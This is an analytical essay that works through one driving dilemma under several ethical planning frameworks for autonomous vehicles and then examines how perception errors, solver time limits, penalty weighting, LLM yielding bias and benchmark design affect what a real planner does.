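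The last two rows correspond roughly to the egoistic and altruistic planners that Tolksdorf and colleagues compared, and the total corresponds to their collective planner. The three planners would each choose a different trajectory here. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) includes a similar "selfish" mode, which counts only the risk that others impose on the car. That mode would brake, because a cyclist can do little damage to someone inside a car.

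### The Munich cost function

The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues adds up costs for overall risk, equality and maximin. With three people in the scene, the overall cost of swerving is (0 + 0.040 + 0.040) / 3, or about 0.027. The differences in risk between the three pairs of people are 0.040, 0.040 and 0, which also average about 0.027. The maximin cost is the greatest harm raised to the power γ. With equal weights of 1 and no responsibility term, the results are:

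| Cost | Brake | Swerve | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Equality | 0.100 | 0.027 | 0.060 |
| Maximin, γ = 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.150 |
| **Sum, γ = 1** | 0.652 | 0.453 | **0.240** |
| Maximin, γ = 5 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| **Sum, γ = 5** | 0.183 | **0.064** | 0.090 |

The car steers into the wall when the exponent γ is 1 and swerves when it is 5, with the choice changing at about 3.6. The exponent here determines whether the car endangers the oncoming driver, though an engineer might treat it as a technical adjustment because Geisslinger and colleagues introduced it only to scale the maximin cost. With γ = 1, the car also swerves if the weight on maximin falls below about 0.15.

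People who are in no danger can also change the result. Suppose four pedestrians stand on the pavement, out of reach of all three trajectories. The averaged costs for overall risk and equality shrink, but the maximin cost stays the same. With γ = 5, the sum is now 0.041 for swerving and 0.039 for the wall, so the car steers into the wall.

The planner's limit on acceptable risk is unlikely to determine which trajectory it chooses. A limit of 0.05 would exclude braking and the wall, but any realistic limit would be far below 0.04 and exclude all three trajectories. The planner would then choose using the costs in the table.

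### Discounting the cyclist's risk

The cyclist broke a rule, so a designer might count the cyclist's risk at less than its full value. If d is the discount, a planner that minimises total risk brakes when

0.150 × (1 − d) + 0.006 < 0.080

which is true once d passes about 0.51. Braking already beats the wall at 0.44, but the swerve is still better until the discount reaches 0.51. A designer who wants this planner to brake must therefore count the cyclist's safety at less than half of anyone else's.

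Geisslinger and colleagues assign a small responsibility to every motor vehicle. If that discounts the risks to the occupant and the oncoming driver by 10%, the discount on the cyclist's risk has to exceed about 56%. They do not specify how large a discount each kind of violation deserves.

In the full Munich cost function, responsibility reduces only the overall-risk term, while the equality and maximin terms still count the cyclist's danger in full. If the designer divides the responsibility term by the number of road users, as Geisslinger does in his thesis, braking scores at least 0.133 with γ = 5, even with a discount of almost 100%. That is worse than both alternatives, so no permitted discount would make the car brake. Without the division, as in the preprint, the car brakes once the discount passes about 80%. Two designers who both consider the cyclist 90% responsible could therefore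 build cars that choose differently.

### Ranked rules

Censi and colleagues suggest ranking collisions that are the car's fault above those that others cause. Measured by expected harm to people, the three trajectories compare as follows:

| Rule | Brake | Swerve | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collisions that are the car's fault | 0 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| 2. Collisions that others cause | 0.156 | 0 | 0 |

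The car brakes because braking is the only trajectory that doesn't violate the top rule. If the top rule is instead a single rule on harm that ignores fault, the car compares the trajectories by their harm totals of 0.156, 0.080 and 0.090, and it swerves.

This table treats a crash into the wall as the car's fault because the car left its lane. A designer could reasonably attribute that crash to the cyclist, who caused the emergency. Braking and hitting the wall would then both score 0 on the first rule, and the second rule would favour hitting the wall by 0.090 to 0.156. If the designer does not rank the two rules, swerving still beats hitting the wall, but braking and swerving cannot be ranked, so the manufacturer chooses between them.

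The rulebook also needs a way to turn uncertain harm into one number. Wongpiromsarn allows several risk measures. Applied to a single top rule on total harm, they give these values:

| Risk measure | Brake | Swerve | Wall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 0.156 | 0.080 | 0.090 | Swerve |
| Value at risk, 90% | 0.52 | 0 | 0.15 | Swerve |
| Value at risk, 95% | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Wall |
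| Average of the worst 10% | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Wall |
| Worst case | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Wall |

The swerve has exactly a 10% chance of a crash, so its value at risk is 0 at the 90% level, which leaves the crash out, and 0.80 at the 95% level, which includes it.

The thresholds that Wongpiromsarn attaches to each rule give the designer even more influence, because changing one can change what the car does even when the ranking of the rules stays the same. Suppose the rule on average harm is followed by a rule against crossing the solid line, then one against damaging property. With a threshold of 0.05 on average harm, no trajectory is acceptable, so the car swerves, which exceeds the threshold by the least. With a threshold of 0.10, swerving and hitting the wall are both acceptable, and the car hits the wall to avoid crossing the line. With a threshold of 0.16, all three trajectories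 are acceptable, and the car brakes because braking breaks neither of the lower rules.

### What the duty of care forbids

Under the principles of D'Amato and colleagues, the car brakes, because swerving would bring the oncoming driver inside the duty-of-care envelope. Hitting the wall is harder to classify, but they conclude that the car "will not intentionally create another collision to resolve the first".

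An observer could not tell from this choice which principle the car was following. A planner that protects only its occupant also brakes, and the cyclist faces the same risk of 0.150 either way. If braking were more dangerous for the occupant than swerving, the occupant-only planner would swerve, but the duty of care would still forbid it.

The principles do not specify how likely a collision must be before it counts as imminent. The planner must predict either that the cyclist and the car will collide or that they will not, and a probability of 0.30 could lead to either prediction. The wider law is less strict about staying in lane than the principles are. D'Amato and colleagues cite a California ruling that ordinary care can include swerving as well as braking, if that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. A jury might have to decide whether a swerve with a 10% chance of a head-on crash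 is reasonable.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has a similar gap, because its rules do not set a probability at which the swerve becomes forbidden. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates those rules, including the duty to avoid an accident if the car can do so without causing another. The swerve has a 90% chance of meeting that condition. The restatement adds a sixth rule, that a car changing lanes need not wait forever for a perfect opening. This rule comes from a passage where the Mobileye engineers reject as over-cautious the idea that careful driving must never affect other road users. The rules would therefore not forbid the swerve just because it made the oncoming driver brake gently.

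### The passive action and learned scores

Conitzer and colleagues' moral solution concept gives no answer here, because the case involves three people with hidden intentions and the cyclist has placed no trust in the car that could be betrayed.

Their passive-action label does apply once a designer has set its terms. Suppose braking is passive and an active option must at least halve the total risk, from 0.156 to 0.078. Swerving reduces it only to 0.080, so the car brakes. If a 40% cut is enough, the limit is about 0.094. The swerve and the wall both meet that limit, and the car swerves because the total risk is lower. Such a requirement also treats all active options alike, although the swerve endangers a stranger and the wall endangers only the car's occupant.

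A learned score cannot decide the case until someone has collected suitable judgements. The model that Noothigattu and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine data has no feature for probability. A new survey could estimate two weights, *a* for total risk and *b* for the risk a manoeuvre adds compared with braking. Swerving adds 0.040 for the driver and 0.034 for the occupant, so the penalties are:

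- Brake: 0.156*a*
- Swerve: 0.080*a* + 0.074*b*
- Wall: 0.090*a* + 0.084*b*

The car swerves if *b* is small, brakes once *b* is about 3% larger than *a*, and never steers into the wall. But the designer might define added risk to include only people whom the cyclist had not already endangered. The occupant then no longer counts toward added risk, and the penalties become 0.080*a* + 0.040*b* for the swerve and 0.090*a* for the wall. The car now steers into the wall once *b* exceeds a quarter of *a*, and it never brakes. The same weights can therefore lead to different choices if the designer defines the feature differently.

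The small study by Mbrice and colleagues suggests that people may reject the swerve without agreeing on an alternative. The researchers link their two raters' dislike of redirecting harm to omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful failures to act. Such raters might accept either steering into the wall, as self-sacrifice, or braking in lane, as the closest option to inaction. The study cannot show which, because its simulated car could not brake.

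### Changing the chance of hitting the oncoming driver

All these results depend on the planner's estimates. Let q be the chance that the swerve ends in a collision with the oncoming car, so far 0.10. The occupant and the driver each face a risk of 0.40q, and the total is 0.80q. If everything else stays the same, the choices change at these points:

| Method | The car swerves if q is | Otherwise it |
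|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk to the occupant | Below 0.015 | Brakes |
| Lowest total risk, cyclist discounted by 60% | Below 0.0825 | Brakes |
| Braking passive, total must be halved | At most 0.0975 | Brakes |
| Lowest total risk | Below 0.1125 | Hits the wall |
| Munich cost, γ = 5 | Below 0.150 | Hits the wall |
| Lowest risk to the worst-off person | Below 0.225 | Hits the wall |
| Lowest harm to the worst-off person | Exactly 0 | Hits the wall |
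| Munich cost, γ = 1 | Exactly 0 | Hits the wall |
| Collisions at fault ranked first | Exactly 0 | Brakes |

If the estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the planner that minimises total risk switches from the swerve to the wall. If it falls to 0.095, the planner with the passive-action label switches from braking to the swerve. Errors this small would be hard to avoid when predicting another driver's reaction within a fraction of a second.

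The methods in the last three rows are insensitive to such errors, but they also respond too little to real differences in risk. If q is only 0.001, the total risk is 0.0008 for swerving and 0.156 for braking, yet a car following the rulebook that ranks fault first still brakes. This creates 195 times as much expected harm to avoid a tiny chance of being to blame. A threshold of 0.01 on the top rule would remove the most extreme cases, since the car would then swerve whenever q was 0.0125 or less.

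No value of q corresponds to the duty of care, because that duty depends on the distance to the oncoming car. D'Amato and colleagues warn that a court could treat the manoeuvre as negligent rather than necessary if the planner cannot detect whether the lane is clear.

When q is 0, every method in the table swerves. The solid line therefore hasn't influenced any of these choices, except in the rulebooks with high thresholds, and the reason not to swerve is the danger to the people in the two cars. A planner that treated the line as a hard constraint would brake or hit the wall even on an empty road. To avoid this, Manas and colleagues describe writing each traffic rule with layers of exceptions. The software can then record that the car crossed the line illegally but an emergency exception justified it.

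### Weighing, ranking and forbidding

The methods differ most in when they let a benefit to one person justify a risk to another. When a planner weighs risks, a large enough benefit to the cyclist can justify any risk to the driver. A ranking prevents this if a higher-ranked rule covers the driver's risk, and a prohibition rules out the swerve altogether. Engineers can write all three as rulebooks, but the notation does not determine which trade-offs are acceptable. A weighted sum is a rulebook with one level, and Wongpiromsarn treats a limit on crash probability as a rulebook with two levels, safety above performance.

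Suppose instead that braking were certain to kill the cyclist. The total for braking would rise above 1 while the swerve stayed at 0.080, so a planner that weighs risks would swerve. The rulebook with fault on top and the duty of care would both still brake. Their defenders can argue that the oncoming driver has done nothing to lose the protection of the law, and that a planner should not trade away one person's safety to lower the total. But the cyclist would then die to spare two people a one-in-ten chance of a moderate injury. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must allow some weighing, and then has to say how much more a risk counts when the car imposes it on a bystander.

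Whether a planner should weigh probability or consider only the worst case depends partly on how far its estimates can be trusted. Ignoring probability would make sense if the planner could estimate the severity of a crash well but not its likelihood. It is harder to defend when the probability estimates are good. A planner that minimised only the greatest possible harm would choose the wall even if hitting it were certain and the chance of a head-on crash were one in a million. Minimising total risk has the opposite weakness, because it gives severe injuries no extra weight. The exponent in the Munich cost function and the percentage in a tail measure each set a compromise between these positions, and in this case changing either number changes who is in danger.

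Changing who is to blame shows how differently the methods handle fault. Suppose the cyclist was riding legally and the car noticed too late, with all the risks unchanged:

| Method | Cyclist at fault | Car at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | Swerve | Swerve |
| Lowest total risk, 60% discount for fault | Brake | Swerve |
| Collisions at fault ranked first | Brake | Swerve |
| Duty of care | Brake | Brake |

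In the two middle rows, the oncoming driver is safe when the cyclist made the mistake and in danger when the car did, although the driver behaves the same way in both cases. This is hard to justify to the driver, though the cyclist would immediately understand the reason for it. A planner that minimises total risk and one that follows the duty of care both ignore fault, but they put different people at risk.

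The frameworks agree more if the car is an empty robotaxi. Hitting the wall then harms nobody, while braking leaves the cyclist with a risk of 0.150 and swerving leaves the driver with 0.040. Planners that minimise total risk, maximin harm or the Munich cost all choose the wall, and so does the rulebook with fault on top, since its rules measure harm to people. A planner that protects only its occupants has no basis for choosing. Read literally, the ban on creating another collision still makes the car brake and risk hitting the cyclist rather than hit the wall.

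## What is lost when a framework becomes vehicle software

A worked example of an ethical framework can state exact probabilities and harms, but a moving car has to estimate them from sensor data. Its software then has about a tenth of a second to choose a trajectory, and in some newer systems a trained neural network makes much of that choice. Engineers who agree on a framework can therefore build cars that would protect different people in the same situation.

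### People the software misses

A planner can only protect people the vehicle's software has detected. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, the planner leaves that person's risk out of the total, cannot treat them as the worst off under maximin, and cannot apply a rule against hitting people to them.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured how often this happens with camera images. They ran eight detection programs on pictures of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and calculated each program's miss rate, the share of pedestrians it failed to mark. A detector gives every detection a confidence score, and engineers decide how high the score must be before the software accepts it. The miss rates of two of the detectors show how much depends on that decision:

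| Minimum confidence | Cascade R-CNN | ALFNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.25 | 5.6% | 34.1% |
| 0.50 | 8.1% | 43.9% |
| 0.75 | 10.8% | 60.6% |

Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate of the eight detectors. A lower detection threshold misses fewer people but produces more false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for a false alarm endangers whoever is behind it. The choice of threshold therefore shifts risk between pedestrians and following drivers before any ethical planner runs.

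The detectors also did worse on pedestrians in side view, which is how someone crossing the road appears from an approaching car, and on people whose lower body was hidden, as it can be when someone steps out from behind a parked car. At a threshold of 0.50, Cascade R-CNN missed pedestrians with a hidden right knee 9.6 percentage points more often than those whose right knee was visible. For a hidden left wrist, the gap was 5.2 points. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that detectors miss children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, and that they are less precise for people with darker skin in poor light.

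These rates come from single images, whereas a car records many frames a second and can add lidar and radar. If a detector missed 8% of people in each frame independently, it would miss the same person in five consecutive frames only about three times in a million. But someone whose legs are behind a parked car in one frame is usually still behind it in the next, so the errors repeat. The study shows which people a camera is more likely to miss, but not how often a car using all its frames and sensors would fail to detect them.

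### When a wrong estimate changes who is protected

Errors in harm estimates can have the same effect as a moral judgement. In the case of the cyclist who cuts in illegally, a planner that minimises total risk swerves, because the total is 0.156 for braking and 0.080 for swerving. If its harm model underestimates the cyclist's injury as 0.20 instead of 0.50, the total for braking falls to 0.066 and the car brakes. The error has the same effect as deliberately discounting the cyclist's injury by 60% because the cyclist was at fault.

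Prediction raises a similar problem, because no sensor measures what a person intends to do. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, published in July 2026 by engineers at the truck-automation company TORC Robotics, describes a research planner that assumes all other road users keep their present speed and direction. It predicts that a child standing at the kerb will stay there for the next three seconds, just as a lamp post would. It predicts that a pedestrian walking towards the kerb at 1.4 m/s will be 4.2 metres further on after those three seconds, perhaps in the car's lane, even if the pedestrian is about to stop.

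In 30 scenarios, the engineers replaced this assumption with each road user's recorded average velocity over the following seconds. Compliance with safety and traffic rules did not change. This is somewhat reassuring about the velocity estimate, but both versions assume a single straight path for each person, so the test does not show what a planner would gain by allowing for the chance that the child steps out.

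Manas and colleagues describe partial remedies. Some perception systems output a set of possible labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Another method uses the rest of the scene to infer objects that the sensors have probably missed. The planner then needs a rule for acting on uncertain information. Treating every uncertain object as the most vulnerable thing it might be would be a moral choice, and it would cause delays.

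Many tests of ethical and legal planning leave out the perception step. TORC's simulator supplies the true position of everything on the road. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) translates British Highway Code rules into logic that software can apply, and assumes that the sensor readings are correct.

### Nine rules and a time limit

The TORC planner shows what happens to a rulebook when a computer has to apply it ten times a second. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers:

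| Tier | Rules | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, road boundary | 100,000,000 |
| Regulation | Speed limit, traffic lights, route | 100,000 |
| Comfort | Braking, jerk, sideways acceleration | 100 |
| Efficiency | Following distance | 1 |

The planner's horizon is three seconds, divided into 30 steps. Limits on acceleration, steering and top speed are hard constraints, but all nine rule families are soft, including the one against collisions.

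The calculation usually takes 28 milliseconds, but without a time limit the slowest took 5.74 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 80 metres in that time. The engineers set the solver to stop after 90 milliseconds of processor time and return the best answer found so far. The longest observed time then fell to 104 milliseconds, slightly over the limit because the solver finishes its current step before stopping. About 12% of calculations reached the limit.

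An unfinished answer may not rank first under the rulebook, or even be physically possible. In the worst case, the position it gave for the next tenth of a second was 15.5 metres from where the car's own controls would have taken it. The engineers correct this by applying the chosen steering and acceleration to a model of the vehicle. When the solver fails altogether, the car brakes gently, so the designers have in effect chosen a passive action for when the ethical calculation gives no result. The long calculations cluster in the hardest scenes, where the choice is likely to matter most. All these times come from a workstation, not a vehicle's computer.

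Other simplifications that save computing time affect how the planner accounts for other road users. It tracks at most three of them, so a fourth has no influence on the trajectory. It represents each one as a disc, which leaves the ends of long vehicles uncovered. In each time step, all the rules in a tier share a single slack, a number that must be at least as large as the worst violation among them. The tier's cost is its weight times the square of the slack.

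If the car should keep 3 metres from a cyclist, measured between their centres, but comes within 2.9 metres, the planner measures the violation as 3² − 2.9² = 0.59 square metres. In that time step the car can come just as close to a second cyclist without increasing the penalty, because the worst violation has not grown. The safety tier thus counts only the worst-treated person, much as maximin does, although the engineers introduced the shared slack to speed up the calculation. The road boundary belongs to the same tier but is measured in metres instead of square metres, so the car could also exceed its boundary limit by 0.59 metres in that step without increasing the penalty. The engineers acknowledge the mixture of units and suggest dividing each violation by its own threshold.

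### What 150 simulated scenarios showed

The engineers tested the planner in 150 scenarios built from Waymo's public recordings of real traffic, and compared it with an exact replay of what the recorded vehicle had done. A separate program checked both against 25 rules. On the 16 safety and traffic rules that do not depend on copying the recorded path, the planner complied 93.6% of the time and the replay 93.7%. Two simpler planners managed 91.8% and 91.5%. The near-tie conceals losses on individual rules:

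| Rule | Replay | TORC planner | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying off non-traversable surfaces | 99.98% | 97.12% | −2.9 |
| Staying on the drivable surface | 100.00% | 97.94% | −2.1 |
| Speed limit | 99.50% | 97.25% | −2.3 |
| Keeping out of bike lanes | 99.04% | 98.08% | −1.0 |
| Following distance | 85.93% | 88.53% | +2.6 |

The first three losses occurred almost entirely in the half of the scenarios where the planner's path differed most from the recorded one. They averaged 4.8 points there and zero in the other half.

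The overall average counts all 16 rules equally, so better following distances help offset driving over the edge of the road. The test's priority scale, which runs up to 10, puts non-traversable surfaces at 9 and following distance at 3. Under a strict ranking, no improvement in following distance could make up for a worse result on non-traversable surfaces. Averaging the rules therefore discards the priority order the evaluation is meant to test. In a random sample of 50 other scenarios, the average shortfall on the 16 rules was also larger, at 1.0 point, though the median was zero.

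The tiers reduced the average shortfall on these rules in the main test. When the engineers gave all four tiers the same weight, the shortfall grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points. When they raised all four weights to the highest value, it was 1.03, so the improvement came from the order of the weights, not their size.

### Why large weights do not make a strict ranking

The planner minimizes a weighted sum of squared violations, so very small violations add almost nothing to the total. Suppose safety has a weight of 1,000 and comfort a weight of 1. If the planner can reduce a comfort violation from 1 to 0.9 by allowing a safety violation of 0.01, it will do so, because the comfort term falls by 0.19 and the safety term rises by only 0.1.

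| Penalty | Cost of the safety violation | Saving on comfort | Does the planner accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.10 | 1² − 0.9² = 0.19 | Yes |
| Linear | 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.10 | No |

A strict ranking would rule out the trade in both rows. In the TORC planner, the weights on safety and comfort differ by a factor of a million, so the same saving in comfort would outweigh only safety violations below about 0.0004. A larger weight lowers the limit on acceptable violations, but never to zero. The engineers describe their weights as a bias towards the higher tiers, not a guarantee. They chose squared penalties because the solver handles smooth curves more reliably than the sharp corner of a linear penalty.

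Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, asked when a weighted sum gives exactly the same answer as a strict ranking. Four of the five researchers had also worked on the TORC planner. A simplified version of one of their examples shows the main result. A car wants to reach a point 10 metres ahead, with a cost of (x − 10)², but a safety rule tells it to stop at 3 metres. With a squared penalty of weight w, the best stopping point is

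x = 3 + 7 / (1 + w)

At a weight of 1,000 the car stops 7 millimetres too late, and no finite weight makes it stop exactly at the line. A linear penalty makes it stop there once its weight reaches 14, because at the line the first cost falls by 14 per metre and the penalty rises at least as fast.

For linear penalties, the group can calculate the whole range of weights that reproduce a ranking at a given moment. This range often contradicts the usual practice of making each tier's weight many times larger than the next. In nine of eleven types of traffic scene, the weights at the centre of the range had ratios of 1:1:1 or about 2:1:1, whereas the group's customary weights were 1,000, 100 and 10. In two types of scene, the comfort tier needed a weight of at least 89 but had only 10, so the car's preference for progress could override the comfort rules.

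The right weights keep changing. None of the fourteen types of scene the researchers examined had a single set of weights that worked at every sampled moment of an episode. In an episode that they checked every tenth of a second, a valid set typically failed at the next check, and none lasted longer than 0.3 seconds. The rules that limited the car's movement changed at almost every check, and the suitable weights changed with them.

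An engineer can avoid weights by solving the tiers in order, fixing each result before starting the next. Three tiers then need four calculations. In the group's unoptimised software, this took a median of 10.85 seconds per decision, compared with 1.14 seconds for one weighted calculation. Both are far too slow for a car. A compromise that used the weighted method and switched to the exact tier-by-tier method when a monitor raised an alarm took 6.10 seconds, and the monitor caught only 55% of the moments when the weights had stopped working.

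Following the ranking exactly at each moment does not guarantee the best driving over a whole trip. The compromise did better than the exact ranking in nine of eleven scenarios when violations were compared over the whole episode, most important first. This result does not pass the researchers' correction for multiple comparisons, so they treat it as a lead for further study. One possible explanation is that a planner that does what is best at every instant can end up in a worse position a few seconds later.

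The theory also applies only to convex problems, in which the average of any two permitted trajectories is also permitted. The problem is not convex when a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, because the average of the two paths runs into the obstacle. The software therefore approximates the problem around one starting trajectory. In a crash dilemma, even with a perfect ranking, the software then chooses only between variations of that trajectory, and the side on which the car passes may depend on where the search began.

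### Where a moral rule can enter a learned driver

An end-to-end system uses a trained network to turn sensor data into a trajectory, with no separate cost function for an engineer to edit. A designer can still influence the system by setting the reward during training, filtering the available manoeuvres, or checking the finished trajectory.

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) puts German motorway rules into the reward but keeps a conventional planner. The reward measures how far the car satisfies or breaks a rule at each moment, and a network learns to estimate the total reward the car can expect from any position onwards. The planner includes this estimate in its cost function, which helps it avoid violations beyond its planning horizon. A planner that looks two seconds ahead may start to overtake a long truck before it registers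 a no-overtaking sign, and then be unable to return to the right-hand lane in time. The trained network began to mark the left lane as undesirable about 70 metres before such a sign, compared with 50 metres for the version without learning.

Huang and colleagues rank safe distance above the overtaking ban, and the ban above a rule against driving faster than traffic on the left. Part of this ranking is lost in the software, because they train a separate network for each rule and leave a designer to combine the networks with weights, which allows the trade-offs that a ranking excludes. They also had to reward progress, with a weight of 8 against 10 for the rule, because the expected reward otherwise fell as the car neared its destination. They support their claims with training curves and maps of predicted values, not with counts of violations avoided.

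A filter acts later, as in the planner Manas and colleagues describe, which looks up the traffic rules for the scene and deletes manoeuvres that would break them. In a no-passing zone, for example, it cannot change lane to overtake. Every rule in the database becomes a hard constraint, so unless someone has also written in the exceptions, the filter could delete the lane change that would avoid a fallen cyclist. The filter also needs a list of named manoeuvres, which a network that outputs only a path does not provide.

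A check on the output needs only the trajectory, so it works with any kind of driver. It can reject a path that exceeds the speed limit or crosses a solid line, but it evaluates one path at a time. Unequal treatment may be visible only across thousands of decisions, each of which looks acceptable alone.

In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in general-purpose language models, which some researchers want to use as a source of common sense for cars. They wrote descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, then added a personal characteristic and changed nothing else. One model, Qwen-3, stopped in 92% of scenes that did not mention gender and 61% of those that described the pedestrian as female. It stopped for only 10% of pedestrians described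 as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of pedestrians described as paralysed and at least 99.6% of those with any other description of disability. For GPT-4o, the differences were small and mostly not statistically significant.

The test did not include any company's cars. The models had no special training for driving, and most were small enough to run on a vehicle's own computer. In a second test, which used images, the models often output a decision not to stop even after classifying the pedestrian as needing the car to stop, which suggests that their answers were unreliable for everyone. The results still show that a principle of equal treatment in the planner gives little protection if another component has already determined whether the car will yield.

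### What operators disclose

In its accounts from 2025 and 2026, Waymo mentions rewards in training and a check on the output, but it does not say what the car does when every proposal fails the check, which is when the order of the car's priorities matters most.

TORC is more open about its equations than Waymo, which carries paying passengers every day but describes its system only in outline. TORC's July paper gives the planner's weights, thresholds and failure rates, but states that the planner does not reflect the safety architecture of any TORC or Daimler Truck vehicle. Daimler Truck, TORC's parent company, has not reviewed the work for regulatory compliance.

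### Tests that reward the wrong thing

The 150 TORC scenarios last about 19 seconds each and add up to 47 minutes of driving. A test this short provides almost no evidence about the rarest and worst events, even though the engineers chose scenes for their complexity.

A high score can also hide violations of rules that rarely apply. The test program divides violations by all the time steps in a scenario, including those in which the rule does not apply. A scenario has about 187 steps, so a car that drives through an occupied crosswalk without slowing still scores 1 − 5/187, or 97.3%, if the crosswalk rule applies for five of them. The TORC planner has no term for yielding at crosswalks or for stop signs, which are among the 12 rules, out of 25, that it does not directly represent. It still scored 93.9% on the crosswalk rule, slightly higher than the replay.

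Scoring a car by its resemblance to a human driver causes another distortion. Two of the 25 rules measure distance from the recorded path, so the replay scores 100% on them by definition. The TORC planner scored 10.1 points lower. Counting all 25 rules, it did worse than the replay in 44 scenarios and better in 32. On the 16 safety and traffic rules alone, it did worse in 30 and better in 34. One of the two path rules allows a deviation of 2.4 metres, so if the recorded driver had passed close to a cyclist, a car that moved a full lane over to leave more room would lose marks.

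The engineers recommend reporting resemblance separately, as some established benchmarks already do. Their own planner depends partly on the recording, because it uses the recorded path as a weak guide and as its route. A car on the road has no recording, so the planner's near-tie with the replay may overstate how well it would perform there.

Tests also depend on thresholds that nobody has authorised. This test requires a side gap of 1.25 metres, and the replay violated that rule in about 45% of time steps. Either the recorded vehicles often passed too close or the threshold is too strict, and the engineers say that such thresholds need recalibrating before anyone uses them as absolute standards. Traffic law does not always supply a number, so programmers have to turn its wording into measurements. Sartor and colleagues point out that under the Highway Code drivers should "take extra care",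 and its rule for stop signs is to wait for a "safe gap".

### What a log can prove

After a crash, an investigator would want to know which rule the car broke and why. In every planning cycle, the TORC planner records how far it departed from each of its nine families of rules. Across the test, it relaxed its route rule in about 17% of time steps, the road boundary in 4.9%, its collision buffer in 2.5% and the speed limit in 1.6%. Relaxing the buffer means coming closer than 3 metres, not hitting anyone. An investigator can use this record to establish whether a car sacrificed clearance before speed, and when.

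The log describes the road only as the planner represented it. If it shows no collision risk until half a second before impact, the pedestrian may have been hidden behind a van, or the detector may have missed someone in plain view. Only the original sensor data can show which happened. The log also contains nothing about rules that the planner does not represent, and it does not show whether a better trajectory existed. To find out whether one did, the investigator would have to rerun the calculation with the same software version and inputs but no time limit.

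Sartor and colleagues simulate a small road network in which monitoring programs record possible violations and other programs later decide whether a legal exception applies. The vehicle can also give, in readable English, the chain of rules that led to its action. This chain is good evidence of why the vehicle acted, because the software used those rules to decide. When a language model produces an explanation alongside a driving decision, as in one system that Manas and colleagues describe, the explanation may be plausible without reflecting what caused the decision.

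### Imperfect values in the open

Engineers who favour explicit rules can accept all these losses and still argue that a trained driving model is worse. Such a model also trades one person's safety against another's convenience, but nobody can read how much weight it gives to each. The TORC planner's published equations show that endangering a second cyclist may add no penalty. An engineer could correct this by giving each road user a separate slack, though the calculation would be slower. Yoldas and colleagues had to put thousands of paired questions to Qwen-3 to find its bias, and their results do not identify which part of the network to change.

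The reply is more persuasive about repair than about safety. A learned driver that injures fewer people may be preferable to a transparent one that injures more, and publishing the values does not show which drives better. Designers can combine the two approaches by placing explicit checks around a learned driver, but the checks cover only what someone has thought to write down.

Explicit values can also mislead. The TORC planner's squared penalties allow it to give up small amounts of safety for comfort, although its list of tiers alone implies that it never does. To predict what such a car would do, a regulator would need to know the ranking, the penalty formula and its units, how many people the planner tracks, and what it does when time runs out.
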